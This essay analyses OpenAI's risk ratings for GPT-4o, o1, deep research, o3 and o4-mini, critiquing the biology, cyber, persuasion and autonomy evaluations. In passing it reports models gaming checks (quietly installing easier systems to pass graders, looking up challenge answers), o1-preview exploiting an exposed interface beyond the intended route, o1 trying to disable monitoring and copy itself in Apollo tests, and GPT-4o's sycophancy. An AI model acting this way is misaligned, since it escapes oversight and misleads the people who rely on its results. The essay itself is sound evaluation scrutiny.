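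GPT-4o was much further from a High rating. Version 1 gives no test for a "country-wide change agent", but someone able to shift opinion across a country should at least be more persuasive than professional articles overall, and GPT-4o was not. This argument is sensible for single messages but weaker for persuasion that works through repeated contact, trust or reputation, which one article or chat would not reveal.

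Version 1's sample scorecard included a test of long-term conversations with a digital "friend" and tests of whether a model could get people to donate money, install a browser extension or hand over their login details. OpenAI reports none of these tests for GPT-4o, although its definition of persuasion covers getting people to act as well as changing their minds.

The omission of long-term contact looks more serious given what happened during testing and after release. In early testing, OpenAI noticed that some users' language suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI admitted that it had no deployment tests tracking sycophancy. Both cases concern a kind of influence that the political experiments could not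 measure, but neither shows that GPT-4o deserved a High rating.

### Why the voice stayed at Low

OpenAI ran a separate experiment on GPT-4o's voice, with over 3,800 participants in US states where the Senate race was not competitive. Participants listened to an audio clip or held a conversation, with either the AI or a human providing the voice. OpenAI measured the change in their hypothetical party preferences immediately afterward and again a week later.

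| Format and time | AI effect | Human effect | AI effect as a share of human effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, immediately | 5.74% | 8.85% | 65% |
| Audio clip, immediately | 6.08% | 7.82% | 78% |
| Conversation, one week later | 0.82% | 1.78% | 46% |
| Audio clip, one week later | −0.72% | 1.19% | Not meaningful |

OpenAI rated the voice Low because it was not more persuasive than a human. Yet the definition of Medium, again, requires only "comparable" effectiveness in a one-to-one conversation with a randomly chosen person. It is a matter of judgment whether 65% or 78% of the human effect is comparable, so a reader could defend Medium. OpenAI seems to have used the harder standard from its sample scorecard, under which a model must be more persuasive than people to leave Low. That would also explain why beating people three times was enough to make the text rating borderline.

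The text and voice ratings are hard to compare because OpenAI tested text chatbots against human-written articles but voice conversations against human conversations, and it measured different political attitudes in the two studies. The results therefore do not establish that GPT-4o was more persuasive in writing than in speech. Most of the humans' persuasive effect had also disappeared after a week, which makes persuasion at this level less alarming, whether it comes from a person or a model.

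### One week of tests and three months of silence

In summer 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests into a single week to meet its May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. Three people familiar with the matter said some of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said, though many employees had expected the model to pass.

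OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners" but recognised the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said the company would allow more time in future. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete the tests but admitted the timing was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". The team had held dry runs, booked human evaluators in several cities, and agreed with company leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests revealed anything alarming.

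These preparations make the account less damning than the launch party makes it seem. But the team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. For GPT-4o, the limited time for analysis matters more than the length of the tests, because the group had to make judgements that the scores didn't settle, such as whether a boost in biology was "meaningful" or whether occasional coding success counted.

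Users had the text model for almost three months before OpenAI published its category ratings. In version 1 of the framework, OpenAI promised to make reports and decisions visible to the board and within the company, but set no date for telling the public. Stein-Perlman had already complained that OpenAI had not published the scorecard and the tests, and said it had been unclear until August whether the system card would include them.

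OpenAI also doesn't date the individual tests, so readers can't tell which results the Safety Advisory Group had seen in May. The voice experiment would hardly have fitted into a single week of testing, because it included a follow-up a week later. OpenAI initially held back some of the model's multimedia features, and outside testers were still working on the voice version in late June.

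## o1: why Medium and not High on biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in two steps. The first system card (OpenAI, 2024), published on 12 September, covers o1-preview, an early version of o1, and o1-mini, a faster version that is good at coding. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), dated 5 December, covers the full o1. The Safety Advisory Group rated all three models Medium for CBRN and persuasion and Low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. GPT-4o had the same ratings except for CBRN, which was Low.

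This time OpenAI published a reason for its rating. In both cards, it writes that the models can help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which meets the Medium threshold. It adds that they do not enable non-experts to create one, because that takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

One success is enough to establish Medium, because it shows that the model helps experts. To rule out High, OpenAI has to show that the model can't enable a beginner, which requires an upper limit on the model's ability. Its results don't provide that limit. In the December card, OpenAI warns readers to treat them as "a lower bound for potential risks", since more prompting or training might bring out more ability.

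### Help for experts

One of OpenAI's three main reasons for thinking that the models help experts was that they did well on long written questions about four of the five stages of making a weapon, often much better than GPT-4o. All of them did poorly on the fifth stage, ideation.

OpenAI also asked 46 biology experts to compare the models' answers with those of human experts who had used the internet. The human answers came from the three best performers in the GPT-4o study, which made the comparison demanding. The evaluators preferred o1's answer 75% of the time for accuracy, 69% for ease of understanding and 80% for ease of execution in a laboratory. In the September round, GPT-4o had scored between 51% and 61% on the same measures. All these figures come from versions without safety training, because the released models refused some of the questions.

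Finally, six biologists used o1 for a week to answer the long questions. All six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone, and two said it gave them information they wouldn't have found online. o1 also made some things up. Six people's impressions, with no comparison group, would be weak evidence by themselves, but they agree with the larger study, and the claim is modest. A mistaken Medium rating would also have done OpenAI little harm.

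The 80% for ease of execution seems to count against the other half of the argument. Nobody carried out the procedures, so the figure reflects only what experts thought when they read them. But easy instructions matter most to people with little experience, so if o1 wrote easier ones than the best human experts did, it might help beginners too.

### From written tests to a novice in a laboratory

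OpenAI states that making a threat takes practical skill and that the models can't replace it. For its tests to support this, the argument has to run roughly as follows:

1. Someone with only basic training lacks the laboratory skill to make a biological threat.
2. A model could make up for this only by coaching the person through practical problems or by doing the work itself.
3. A model able to coach that well would match experts on written questions about laboratory problems.
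4. The models did not match experts.
5. The models could not do the work themselves either.

The relevant tests for choosing between Medium and High are those on laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. Questions about planning a weapon have little bearing on the choice, since a person can know the plan and still fail in the laboratory. OpenAI ran three such laboratory tests in September and added harder ones in December.

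| Test and card | What it measured | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (September) | Fixing errors in common laboratory protocols; 108 multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o 57%; o1-preview 81% | 79% (experts with internet) |
| Cloning Scenarios (September) | Working out the results of multi-step DNA experiments; 33 multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o 39%; o1-preview 36–39% | 60% (experts with specialist software) |
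| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (both) | Know-how that people outside the field rarely have; multiple choice | GPT-4o 67%; o1-preview 67–69% (September scores) | 57% median expert; 80% expert consensus |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (December) | The ProtocolQA problems without answer options | o1 8 points above GPT-4o, but below both human scores | 42% median expert; 57% expert consensus |
| BioLP-Bench (December) | Similar troubleshooting, with short written answers | o1-preview 36%; o1 33–34% | 38.4% average expert |
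| Virology troubleshooting (December) | Laboratory problems with images; 350 multiple-choice questions | o1 59%, 18 points above GPT-4o | Not given |
| Tacit knowledge brainstorm (December) | 50 open questions drawn from experts' own careers | o1 at least 11 points above GPT-4o | Not given |

The human scores for the first two tests come from FutureHouse, which created the tests. OpenAI's September card has no human scores for any of its three laboratory tests.

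OpenAI tested the fifth premise by giving models computer tasks that a laboratory assistant might do, such as ordering DNA. It concluded that models could not yet automate this kind of work. But the scores depended heavily on the set-up. On the task of finding a published genetic sequence, the released o1-preview succeeded every time with OpenAI's own tools and never with an outside company's browser. On the ordering task, o1-mini always succeeded with the browser and never without it. OpenAI says it counted successes over ten attempts, but some entries are 17% and 83%, which look more like one and five out of six. Results that vary this much are poor evidence of what the models could not do. They also cover computer tasks, and a model that failed all of them could still be good at coaching a person.

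### Righetti's critique

In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, Luca Righetti (2024) argued that a test can rule out a model's ability to help novices only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails it. He found none of the three September tests convincing by that standard. Righetti worked at Open Philanthropy, which had funded ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, but wrote in a personal capacity.

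He thinks ProtocolQA is easy enough that a model that failed it would probably be a poor laboratory coach, since it covers basic protocols and is multiple-choice. But o1-preview didn't fail. It scored 81%, about the same as the experts' 79%, and with 108 questions the score could easily be off by seven points in either direction.

The cloning questions have the opposite fault. Here o1-preview scored well below the experts, but the questions are hard. Each takes a specialist between 10 minutes and an hour, and FutureHouse wrote them to test whether models could assist professional researchers. A model could fail this test and still be very useful to a beginner, and some threats involve no molecular cloning. Righetti also wondered whether the measurement had gone wrong, because four of the five models OpenAI compared scored exactly 39.4%. The test has only 33 questions, so that score means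 13 correct answers. Ties are more likely on such a short test, though a four-way tie is still odd.

On the tacit knowledge test, he could not tell whether the models had failed, because OpenAI had not yet given any human score. Even widely used question sets contain many flawed questions, so a score of 69% might already have matched an expert's. An average might also hide large differences between pathogens.

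Righetti thought a beginner working with o1-preview might do better than the model did alone. In OpenAI's earlier study, novices scored 20–30% on long biology questions with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o. In the September card, GPT-4o working alone scored close to zero on what appears to be the same kind of question. Righetti admitted that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the marking in between, so the comparison is only suggestive. He also reported contrary evidence from the US AI Safety Institute, which had given o1-preview and other models DNA software and seen no clear improvement on the cloning questions.

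Righetti's most basic complaint was that OpenAI had released o1-preview without testing anyone in a laboratory. OpenAI wrote in September that it was developing such tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and was using the multiple-choice questions as an "early indicator". Righetti said he could not tell whether o1-preview was High, and doubted that OpenAI could either. He also gave OpenAI credit for publishing enough for outsiders to check its reasoning, which other companies often did not.

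### The best reply

The December card has better evidence for the Medium rating. OpenAI removed the answer options from ProtocolQA and gave the new version to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Every model scored below the median scientist, which suggests that o1-preview matched the experts in September partly because it could choose from a list of answers. OpenAI also added the missing human scores for the tacit knowledge test. All the models beat the median expert on that test, but none reached the consensus score of 80%.

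This is evidence for the fourth premise, though the gap is sometimes small. On BioLP-Bench, o1-preview scored less than three points below the experts. The benchmark's author commented under Righetti's post that these experts were graduate students, because there was no money for more senior ones. The author was also troubled that two tests of supposedly similar skills gave such different results. GPT-4o had scored 53% on ProtocolQA but 17% on BioLP-Bench, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 48% and 7%. Righetti replied that BioLP-Bench might be harder, since the human experts had also scored about half as well on it as on ProtocolQA.

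The weaker step is the third premise, that a useful coach would have to match an expert. A beginner may not need a tutor as good as the median scientist. A model that answers a third of the troubleshooting questions correctly, and can be asked repeatedly at any hour, might help a great deal. Or its wrong answers might ruin the work, because a beginner can't tell which ones are wrong. OpenAI would have to watch beginners trying to do the work using the model to find out, because a written test can't settle this.

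A defender of the rating can also argue that written answers hardly matter, because much laboratory skill comes from practice. A beginner may not notice that a step has gone wrong, or may be unable to describe the problem well enough to ask about it. In that case, even a model with perfect answers would leave the beginner stuck. This is the strongest reading of OpenAI's sentence about hands-on skills, and it may well be true. But it is a general belief about tacit knowledge, and OpenAI gives no source for it in either card. The written tests can't support it either, because it implies that their results are irrelevant.

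OpenAI evidently did not treat this belief as a fixed rule, which would also keep every chat model below the novice threshold, however capable it became. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of o3 to reach High. If a better model can overcome a beginner's lack of skill, OpenAI needed evidence that o1 had not yet done so. Its best evidence was that o1 wrote worse answers than experts on some tests.

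I would not go as far as to say the rating was wrong.

The December biology tests do not include the laboratory results that could have settled the matter. In July 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* still described the laboratory's work with OpenAI as laying the groundwork for safeguards. A laboratory trial is feasible, since Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes one with 153 participants over eight weeks.

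According to NIST, the US standards agency, the American and British AI Safety Institutes also tested o1's biological, cyber and software abilities before its release and shared their findings with OpenAI. OpenAI left these findings out of the system card. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) lists LAB-Bench, the collection that includes ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, as a basis for the American biology tests, so those tests were at least partly the same kind of written evidence.

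Safeguards could have limited the harm from a mistaken rating. By December, OpenAI had filtered sensitive material out of the training data, written new refusal policies and increased its monitoring for CBRN misuse, although a Medium rating did not require it to. But in September, when red teamers used automated methods to rephrase requests that the models had refused, o1-preview resisted only 44% of the time and o1-mini 15%. Those attacks were not specifically about biology, but the results make it hard to argue that refusals would have been enough if the models could have guided a novice.

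### The other routes to High

Under version 1, a model also reached High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat. The laboratory-skill argument does not apply to experts, who already have the skill. OpenAI reported no test of this in September but reported one in December. Specialists from Signature Science, a national-security contractor, tried 34 scenarios with a version of o1 that had no safety training, and rated 22 of them Medium and 12 Low. The model summarised published work well, but the specialists found no significant help in designing threats that were both new and feasible. This is more direct evidence than anything OpenAI had on novices, because the specialists were the kind of people the threshold describes. The result still depends on how inventive they were in 34 attempts.

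For nuclear and radiological weapons, nine experts held 42 conversations with a version of o1 without safety training. The final ratings were 32 Low and 10 Medium, after further reviewers lowered four initial ratings of High. OpenAI then rated the released model Low in this area, noting that it had refused all the Medium and High prompts. This fits poorly with the Safety Advisory Group's decision to keep the category as a whole at Medium after mitigations "to err on the side of caution". The Low rating did not change the scorecard because the biological and chemical result was already Medium. OpenAI used no classified information and acknowledged that this limited what it could assess.

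### Low in cybersecurity

OpenAI again used capture-the-flag challenges, this time allowing 12 attempts at each and up to 60 rounds of tool use. The scores were well above GPT-4o's and rose further when OpenAI changed its method.

| Model and card | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, near-final version (September) | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| o1-preview, final version (September) | 43% | 0% | 7.3% |
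| o1-preview (December, revised method) | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1 (December) | 46% | 13% | 13% |

In under three months, o1-preview's score on the collegiate challenges rose from 0% to 25%. OpenAI writes that the December results "differ slightly" from the earlier ones, and the rating stayed at Low. Either the threshold for Medium was above 25%, or the Safety Advisory Group relied on something other than these scores. OpenAI doesn't explain which. As with GPT-4o, it tested the models without a skilled human working alongside them.

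One incident in September suggests more skill than the percentages do. A bug had stopped a challenge's server from starting, so o1-preview could not solve the challenge as intended. It scanned the network, found a control interface left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the server with an instruction to print the flag. OpenAI described this as benign troubleshooting, but also as an example of a model gathering more resources to reach its goal. For most of the professional challenges they solved, the two September models also used shortcuts the organisers hadn't foreseen. Real attackers look for shortcuts too, so these successes deserve some weight.

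None of this brings o1 near High, because a model that fails seven out of eight collegiate exercises is very unlikely to break into well-defended targets without human help.

### Low in autonomy

The o1 models failed all of OpenAI's main tests of acquiring resources and setting up AI systems, but did well on simplified parts of those tests. As with GPT-4o, a few attempts passed the automatic grader but not human review. In some of these attempts, the model had quietly installed an easier system than the one it was told to use.

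The objection to GPT-4o's Low rating, that well-specified coding on a toy codebase is enough for Medium, is stronger for o1. o1 solved 40.9% of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software faults, and scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o on OpenAI's interview coding problems. With ten attempts, o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 37% of a set of machine-learning competitions. OpenAI justified o1's Low rating by pointing to self-improvement, resource acquisition and self-exfiltration (a model copying itself out of its developer's control), but did not mention the coding clause.

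METR, an outside tester, found that o1-preview and o1-mini did not outperform the best public model, but could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities. It had worked with o1-preview for only six days, after about a week with an earlier version. When METR later tested an early version of o1 with tools adapted to it, the model did about as well as people given two hours per task. METR estimated that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, such as errors in using the tools. This weakens the case against High, which depends on the models failing. That case is still reasonable, because o1-preview made real progress on only two of the seven difficult AI research tasks that METR tried.

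Apollo Research tested whether o1 would scheme when strongly instructed to pursue a goal. The model tried to switch off an apparent monitoring system in 5% of cases and to copy itself elsewhere in 2%. Apollo thought catastrophic outcomes were unlikely because o1 did not seem capable enough of acting on its own, but it had not designed its tests to measure that ability. Its conclusion therefore also depends on the autonomy result.

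### Medium in persuasion

o1's Medium rating for persuasion was firmer than GPT-4o's "borderline" one. OpenAI had human evaluators rate replies by people and models to posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. By December, a reply from o1 or GPT-4o had roughly an 80–90% chance of being rated above a randomly chosen human reply. OpenAI used the term "clear superhuman performance" only for scores above 95%.

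That figure is the closest thing to a published cut-off in either card, and it supports the verdict fairly well. A "country-wide change agent" should be more persuasive than nearly everyone on an internet forum. But the margin was not large, and the evaluators judged how persuasive a reply seemed, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

Reasoning did not make o1 better at writing political messages. When short social-media posts were compared, a version of o1 without safety training won 47.1% of the time against the current GPT-4o, and the released version refused to write the posts. o1 did better at manipulating another model. Playing a con artist, the released version got GPT-4o to hand over money in 27% of 1,000 conversations, but it collected only 4% of the money available. OpenAI treated this result as background to the rating, which is sensible because a chatbot told to play the victim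 may be much easier or much harder to fool than a person.

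## Deep research: Medium in every category

Deep research is a tool inside ChatGPT that investigates a question on the web and writes a report with citations. It runs on an early version of o3, the reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025, which was trained further in browsing. It works on a user's request for 5 to 30 minutes. It searches, reads web pages and PDFs, changes its plan based on what it finds, and writes and runs Python code to analyse data. The code runs in a closed environment, so the model reaches the internet only through its browser.

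OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated 25 February, reports that the Safety Advisory Group rated the model Medium in all four categories. Deep research was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium in cybersecurity. Within a few weeks of this system card, OpenAI also published those for o3-mini, a small and fast reasoning model (OpenAI, 2025), and GPT-4.5, its largest language model at the time (OpenAI, 2025).

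| Category | o3-mini (31 January) | Deep research (25 February) | GPT-4.5 (27 February) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | Low |

o3-mini was the first model to reach Medium in autonomy. GPT-4.5 came out last but scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the tests.

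### Three weeks without a system card

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February for subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan, with no system card. The next day it added a note to its launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025), saying that it had tested the underlying model and found it to be Medium risk. It promised to publish a system card when it extended access to the cheaper Plus plan. It did both on 25 February, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog.

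Mowshowitz asked OpenAI about the delay and reported its position in *We're in Deep Research* (2025). The company runs its safety tests before even a limited release, but considers itself obliged to publish the results only when a model reaches Plus users, free users or outside developers. He thought this threshold was wrong because anyone willing to pay could use the Pro version. He also thought the launch strongly violated the spirit of the commitments companies had made to the White House and in Seoul to publish safety information. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed that gradual release was valuable but objected that this didn't mean "anything goes" at $200 a month.

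A limit of 100 queries a month reduces what an attacker could do, and Mowshowitz guessed that the tool was probably safe, but he complained that nobody outside OpenAI could check. The note gave only the overall rating, which had been Medium since GPT-4o, so for three weeks outsiders could not see that the cybersecurity rating had risen a level. OpenAI also ran more tests before widening access, and it does not say which of the published results it already had on 2 February.

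### Looking up the answers

A model that can browse may find the answer to a test question instead of working it out. OpenAI calls this contamination. Testers normally prevent it by keeping the questions out of the training data, but that does not help if the model can look up the solutions on a public website. OpenAI had already run into this problem with GAIA, a public benchmark of real-world questions. The answers had leaked so widely that OpenAI blocked several websites before running the test.

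The hacking tests were especially vulnerable to contamination because OpenAI used more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges, and people who solve such challenges often publish explanations. In many attempts, deep research found crucial steps or the flag itself in an explanation of the same challenge. Other cases were harder to classify. The model might come across part of a solution without looking for one. It might also look for a solution and find only one for a different challenge, which OpenAI did not count as contamination.

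OpenAI first checked that all the challenges could be solved offline, then ran them with the browser on and off. Removing the contaminated attempts from the browsing results left some challenges with fewer than 12 valid attempts, so OpenAI compared the two conditions by the success rate for a single attempt.

| Challenge level | Browser off, 12 attempts | Browser on, 12 attempts | Browser on, single attempt | The same, contaminated attempts removed |
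|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

After the correction, the single-attempt scores with and without browsing were within the margin of error of each other. OpenAI concluded that most of the apparent benefit of browsing came from contamination.

Removing attempts can also bias the score. If the model looked for help mainly when it was stuck, the remaining attempts are the easier ones, and the corrected score is too high. But some of the discarded attempts might have succeeded without the hint, which would make the corrected score too low. The test with the browser off has neither problem, so its agreement with the corrected score is reassuring.

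Contamination also matters less to a below-High rating than it first appears to, because looking up answers can only raise a score. A model that misses the High threshold with this help would also miss it without. OpenAI makes this argument when it writes that no model met the High threshold "even under our most generous estimate". Contamination doesn't undermine the Medium rating either, because the score with the browser off was enough for it. The estimate could have been more generous, though. OpenAI adjusted the settings and tools to improve the results of the version without safety training, but only with the browser off.

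### How far from High in cybersecurity

OpenAI does not publish the scores at which Medium and High begin, but its ratings give a rough idea. Only the collegiate and professional challenges count, since OpenAI says in the o3-mini card that it does not use the high-school set in risk evaluations. o1-preview stayed at Low after solving 25% of the collegiate challenges, and o3-mini after solving 21% of the professional ones. Deep research reached Medium after solving 55% of the collegiate challenges and 47% of the professional ones. If High is also defined by these scores, it must require more than 91% on the collegiate set or more than 70% on the professional set.

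That would leave little room for improvement on the collegiate challenges. But with the browser off, deep research failed almost half of them even with 12 attempts at each, so a rating below High is still reasonable. The case for it is weaker than it was for o1, which failed seven out of eight.

Another reason OpenAI gives is that these challenges are much simpler than real operations. A contestant knows that a flaw exists, gets a hint and faces no defenders, whereas a real attacker must chain several flaws together, avoid detection and work out which weaknesses matter. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of High risk. But it doesn't show that deep research lacked the skills a real attack requires, because OpenAI had not yet tested for them. It was still planning a "cyber range", a simulated network in which a model could attempt a whole operation.

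### "On the cusp" in biology

Like o1, deep research is rated Medium for biological and chemical threats because it can help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. The version without safety training scored above 20% on the long written questions for every stage of making a weapon, including ideation, where the o1 models had done poorly.

OpenAI's argument against a High rating had changed. For o1, it wrote that the models could not replace hands-on laboratory skills, and for o3-mini, that they could not "yet" do so. In its summary for deep research, OpenAI dropped this claim and warned instead that several evaluations showed its models "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". A model that could do this would be rated High, and OpenAI expected its models to reach that threshold "in the near future".

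Without the sentence on laboratory skills, the argument for a rating below High has to rest on test scores and expert opinion:

1. A model that could meaningfully help novices would match experts at laboratory troubleshooting.
2. Deep research does not match them.
3. Experts who tried the model did not think it would enable a novice.

The scores support the second premise only in part.

| Test | Deep research | Human score |
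|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 27–28% | 42% median expert; 54% expert consensus |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 68–72% | 63% expert at the 80th percentile; 80% expert consensus |
| BioLP-Bench | Above the human score | 38.4% average expert |
| Virology troubleshooting | 55% as released; 62% without safety training | 40% average |

The human score for virology comes from OpenAI's card for GPT-4.5. Of the four tests, deep research scored below the median or average human only on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, where it got 28%, 14 points less than the median expert. That gap is too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions, since with 108 questions the score could be off by eight or nine points in either direction. As with o1, it is doubtful whether a useful tutor needs to do as well as the median expert.

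The third premise is weaker than it looks. The experts, who had seen the test results and used the model to a limited extent, concluded that "the average novice would not be fully enabled". But OpenAI describes High as meaningful help to novices, and a model can help people meaningfully without fully enabling them. An above-average novice might also manage with less help. The experts' conclusion could therefore be true of a model that belonged in High.

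A separate group of specialists tested how well deep research could help design new threats, which is the other route to a High rating. They worked through 31 scenarios and found it better than o1 at connecting knowledge from different sources. None of its answers was both novel and feasible, and none of the scenarios reached High.

### Whether "close to High" and "not High" fit together

The two claims don't contradict each other, since a model can be just below a threshold, but they draw on different results. The best evidence that deep research was not High is ProtocolQA Open-Ended, where it was not close to the median expert. It scored 28%, four points above o1 and 14 points below the median expert.

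The other tests suggest that the model was close to High, or already past the point where scores could rule High out. But they show little progress over earlier models that came with no such warning. o1 had scored 59% in virology, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI rated Low, had scored 67% on tacit knowledge. OpenAI doesn't name the evaluations behind its warning. It may have given weight to the specialists' remarks or to the overall pace of progress. It may also have been thinking of unreleased models, since it wrote about "our models" in general.

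A more serious problem is that OpenAI again describes its results as a lower bound on what the model can do. If OpenAI thought its models were close to High, its tests were weaker evidence that they hadn't reached it, because somewhat better prompting or more time might be enough to get them there.

OpenAI does not report what score would make biology High, how far it estimates deep research was from that level, or how likely the rating is to be wrong. The human scores are useful for comparison, but OpenAI does not present them as thresholds, and deep research had already passed some of them. The rating could fairly be read as "probably not High, with less confidence than for o1", but the scorecard gives both models the same rating.

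The warning was more useful to readers than the rating. It also had some bearing on OpenAI's obligations, because version 1 required tighter security once the company forecast that a model would reach High. OpenAI wrote that it was "intensifying" its investment in safeguards, but did not connect this to the requirement. In April, the full o3 did not reach High under version 2, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, as a precaution. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes that system as combining deep research with Operator, an agent that carries out tasks in a browser. The forecast therefore turned out roughly right within five months, though by then OpenAI had reworded the threshold and did not claim to have proved the capability.

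### Coding and autonomy

The Medium rating for autonomy depends on the clause that makes competence at well-specified coding tasks enough. OpenAI had seemed to ignore that clause when it rated GPT-4o and o1. Deep research solved 68% of the problems from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 48% for o1.

OpenAI had first applied the clause to o3-mini, which shows how much a rating can depend on the test set-up. A near-final version of o3-mini scored 61% with OpenAI's own editing and debugging tools. The launch version, with simpler software, scored only 39%, below o1. GPT-4.5 scored 38% and stayed at Low. OpenAI does not say in the text of GPT-4.5's card which software it used, so some of the difference between the two ratings may come from the tools.

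To explain why deep research was not High, OpenAI reused a sentence from the o3-mini card, which said the model "still performs poorly" on tests of real machine-learning research. In one of those tests, a model has to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI staff. o3-mini scored 0%, apparently because it kept trying to use a tool that didn't exist. Deep research scored at least 35%, since it beat GPT-4.5 by 35 points, even with browsing turned off to protect OpenAI's code. "Poorly" better describes deep research's result on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, where it won a medal in 11% of them, the same as o1 and o3-mini.

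Deep research was still some way from High, because reproducing a change that someone else has specified is not open-ended research. But the gap had narrowed, and readers can't tell this from the repeated sentence.

### Persuasion and the price of the product

Deep research's replies to ChangeMyView posts had an 80–90% chance of being more persuasive than a human reply, about the same as earlier models' replies. In one manipulation game, it played a con artist and got GPT-4o to pay in 36% of conversations. GPT-4.5 got paid more often, but OpenAI reports that deep research took 21% of the available money, the largest share of any model. In another game, where the model tries to make its partner say a secret word, it won only 24% of the time, less often than GPT-4o.

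In its summary, OpenAI relied less on these scores than on the product's limits. Deep research is slow, expensive and restricted to a small number of queries, so anyone running a mass campaign would probably choose another model. That is a sensible point about how people would use the tool in February 2025, but version 1 of the framework defines the levels by how persuasive a model is, and price and speed can change while persuasiveness stays the same. At launch, OpenAI promised a faster, cheaper version with much higher limits, although it would run on a smaller model.

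## o3 and o4-mini: below High under the revised framework

OpenAI published version 2 of its framework on 15 April 2025 and applied it the next day. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports the Safety Advisory Group's finding that neither model reaches High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. o4-mini is the smaller model, and both can browse the web, run Python and analyse images while they reason.

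OpenAI dropped the scorecard and the persuasion tests, and rated o3 and o4-mini below High in all three remaining categories. On biology, it repeated the finding that had led it to rate earlier models Medium. It also repeated its warning that its models are "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

### Biology: which experts the models had to match

OpenAI reports four biological tests.

| Test | o3 and o4-mini | Human score |
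|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on the five stages of making a weapon | Helpful-only versions above 20% at every stage | None given |
| Virology troubleshooting (350 multiple-choice questions) | Above the human score | 40% average |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (108 short-answer questions on faulty laboratory protocols) | All below the consensus; all below the median except helpful-only o3 with browsing | 42% median expert; 54% expert consensus |
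| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (multiple choice) | Above the 80th-percentile expert, below the consensus | 63% expert at the 80th percentile; 80% expert consensus |

Both models therefore beat a human comparison score on two tests, and one version of o3 matched or beat the median scientist on a third. The virology result means little by itself, because GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low, also beat the human average. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that AI systems have overtaken experts on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind.

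The ProtocolQA result is harder to set aside. OpenAI's case for o1 and deep research relied on the idea that a model able to coach a novice would match experts at laboratory troubleshooting. Deep research scored 14 points below the median scientist. Helpful-only o3 with browsing did not fall below the median at all, and it is the version closest to the one the framework tells OpenAI to test, with almost no refusals and the best available tools. To keep the verdict, the argument has to use a higher standard:

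1. A model that could meaningfully help novices would match the consensus of experts on laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge.
2. No version of o3 or o4-mini did.

The second premise is true. The first is much less plausible than it was when the standard was the median scientist. OpenAI does not explain how it calculated the consensus, but the score is presumably what experts achieve when their answers are combined. It was already doubtful that a useful tutor must match one scientist, let alone a panel.

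At least some of the benefit of browsing is probably real, though OpenAI could answer that browsing inflated the ProtocolQA score. OpenAI warns that online discussion of this published benchmark may have contaminated the results, and helpful-only o3 stayed below the median without browsing. But browsing also raised the released o3's score by 7% on the tacit knowledge questions, which OpenAI has never published, so leaked answers can't explain that gain.

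Chance is another possible explanation. The margin of error on this test is about nine points, so the best version of o3 may have been slightly worse than the median scientist, and versions that scored just below the median may have been slightly better. OpenAI's confidence intervals don't settle this, because they reflect how much a model's answers vary between attempts at the same question and leave out most of the effect of which questions are in the test. OpenAI acknowledges that such intervals can be too narrow.

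OpenAI did not rely on its earlier claim about hands-on laboratory skill, and it also published less evidence than it did for deep research. It reports no expert opinion on whether o3 would enable a novice, no scenarios in which specialists tried to design new threats, and no chemical tests, although the verdict covers chemical weapons. The framework allows biological results to stand for the whole category, on the grounds that biological threats are potentially more severe. That is a good reason to test biology first, but it gives no reason to think that a model too weak to help with a biological weapon is also too weak to help with a chemical one.

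The UK AI Security Institute did test the models' chemical abilities, and both it and its American counterpart tested biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI names the two institutes in the card but gives none of their results. The institutes had published a joint report on o1, in which they warned against reading their findings as a sign that the model was safe to release.

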